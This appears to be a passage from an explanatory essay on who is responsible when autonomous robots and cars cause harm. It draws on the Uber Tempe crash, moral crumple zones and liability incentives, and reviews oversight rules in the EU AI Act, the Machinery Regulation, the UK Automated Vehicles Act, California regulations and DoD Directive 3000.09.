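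The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements.

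Uber's test programme looks similar. The company relied on the operator to deal with jaywalkers. She knew that watching the road was her job but had probably learned to expect little trouble.

Naming a responsible person helps motivate them to prevent harm, because they know others will hold them to account, but it doesn't make them capable of preventing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent harm, not just somebody to blame afterwards.

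They also give operators a duty to check in advance whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make that check possible. For a robot operator, the check could be as simple as testing the stop command at the start of each shift. A supervisor who doesn't run the test shares the blame for a dead server, unless their screen offers no way to run it.

The person who satisfies the tracing condition can be anywhere in the chain, including a designer who finished work on the robot years ago. A robot could therefore meet both conditions on a day when nobody was able to stop it.

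### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied who gets blamed when control is spread across many people and machines in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, despite having limited control over the technology, and so protects its reputation.

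One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot gave control back to the pilots, without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The French investigators described a combination of causes that included the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

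Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only fault is officially the pilot's. Elish also points out that the US regulation making the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft has stayed the same for decades, while computers have taken over more of the flying.

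In 2015 Tesla proposed letting its cars change lanes by themselves if the driver approved each change by touching the turn signal. The signal would record that a person had approved the lane change, but it would make the change safer only if the driver had looked first.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. It showed the technicians an error message suggesting that it had not delivered the dose, so they delivered it again. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to know that anything was wrong, and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer.

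In Tempe, by contrast, television stations soon began replaying a video of the operator looking down. Within days, the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She picked cases that show the pattern, so her cases don't tell us how common it is. An operator in a crumple zone can still have done something wrong. The pilots of Flight 447 at first had the knowledge and altitude to recover, and the Uber operator was watching a television show.

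### What happened to the operator and to Uber

The authorities in Arizona reached separate decisions on Uber and on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reports that a prosecutor from neighbouring Yavapai County took over the Uber decision because the local county had a potential conflict of interest. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, noted that her office did not explain its reasons further. BusinessLIVE's *Uber found not criminally liable for fatal self-driving car crash* (2019) reports that she recommended further police investigation of the operator's conduct.

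Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony, on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

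| | The operator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Could have prevented the death | Probably, by watching the road | Yes, for example by keeping two people in the car, checking the camera recordings or letting the car brake at once |
| Answered for it in a criminal court | Yes | No |
| Paid the family | No settlement reported | Reached a settlement quickly |

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to respond. Vasquez therefore did not need to respond instantly, though the Arizona State Law Journal article discusses whether it was reasonable to expect that of her or anyone else. Under Matthias's conditions it was fair to blame her, because she could have looked up and knew that doing so was her job.

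The treatment of Uber is harder to defend if control is the test, since the company had more ways to prevent the death and much more time to use them. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, while some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link. The criminal requirements easily fit a person streaming a show at the wheel, but not a safety culture that worsened through many separate decisions. The prosecutor also reached her decision months before the NTSB published its findings about the company.

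The prosecution can't have caused Uber's main safety improvements, because the company had made them by December 2018, 21 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez. Fear of lawsuits and prosecution may have contributed to them, along with the publicity and the federal investigation, but we can't separate their effects.

### When blame makes people careful

Naming a responsible person can make a robot safer, because people who expect to answer for a harm often try harder to prevent it. Whether it does depends on who carries the liability and what that person can change.

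Take the operator who catches only 12% of the harms caused by a wrong goal. Suppose the threat of prosecution makes her more attentive, so that she notices 40% of these harms instead of 30%, and acts in time in 95% of cases instead of 80%. She still understands only half of what she notices:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.19

That is a real improvement, but she still fails to prevent four in five harms. Threats can stop an operator from bringing a phone into the car, but they do less to keep her attention from fading, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied even to highly motivated people. An operator who expects to be blamed also has a reason not to report close calls, which engineers need to know about.

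Liability can do more when it falls on a company. Suppose the robots' route past the school leads to one injury every two years, and each injury leads to $200,000 in damages. Sending the robots round the block would cost $30,000 a year in lost time. If the company expects to pay the damages in full, the school route costs it $100,000 a year and it will choose the detour. If it expects to pay only a fifth, because the operator gets the blame or families settle for little, the school route costs it $20,000 a year and it will keep using that route. Naming the operator makes the robot more dangerous when it shifts the blame away from the company in this way.

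So the incentive works if the people who are liable can foresee the harm, have time to prevent it, and expect to pay close to its full cost. They also have to expect that somebody will find out. Austin's school district knew about Waymo's violations because its buses had cameras. A small company with little money may not be able to pay for a death. Insurance then protects the victim, but it gives the company a reason to be careful only if the premium depends on its precautions.

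These conditions fit managers better than operators. After the Cruise crash, the chief executive and the chief operating officer had most of a day to consider whether to take the fleet off the road. Personal liability might have changed their decision, but it could not have helped a remote assistant who connected after the car had started to move.

### What the rules demand

Lawmakers have asked for both able operators and answerable ones, sometimes in the same law.

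Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) deals mainly with whether overseers are able to do their job. Makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remember that people tend to over-rely on machines, override the system's output and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The supervisor with the dead server would not meet this standard.

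However, the overseer's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum success rate for overseers. It also directs their attention to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Those terms describe a robot that carries out its goal badly, but it's less clear that they cover one that smoothly carries out the wrong goal. The article's general aim, though, is to reduce risks to health and safety from any source.

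Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would usually include any robot subject to Article 14. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

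The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023), due to apply from 20 January 2027, is more concrete about machines that move by themselves. Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, the function must let a remote supervisor stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The function must also give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movements, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires them to step in. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active, so a company can't comply merely by listing a supervisor. But the alert depends on the machine recognising danger, and a robot that gives no weight to children may not send one when it endangers them at a school gate.

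Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in separating the three questions. Under the Act, a car drives autonomously only if no person is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", so a car that needs a watchful human does not qualify. The Act calls a person at the wheel of an approved car the user-in-charge and generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself, while a company is responsible for the driving. Compensation falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

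The user-in-charge can lose that protection by ignoring a demand to take over. Under the Act, this duty depends on the person being able to perceive the demand and having time to prepare while the car keeps driving safely. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed company must detect and deal with problems. The government has aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

California has long regulated remote operators as individuals. Its 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required the company to certify that each remote operator held the right class of driving licence and had enough training to do the job safely. A licence and a training record are weak evidence of ability, and neither would rule out an error like the Austin assistant's wrong answer about the school bus.

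The state's 2026 revision adds a requirement to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and outsiders can check whether companies comply. During the power cut, a San Francisco dispatcher had waited far longer than that for Waymo to answer. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so officers no longer need to find a driver. The notice identifies who must answer for the violation and gives the company a record of faults that its staff may have missed.

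The US Department of Defense combines the two demands in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. But its definition of operator-supervised weapons requires the operator to be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. This specifies the result the operator must be able to achieve and accounts for the limited time many supervisors have to intervene.

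The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, whether or not anybody can stop the weapon after launch. It is fair to hold a commander to that standard for the launch, which is his own decision. Sparrow's objection concerns what the weapon does on its own afterwards.
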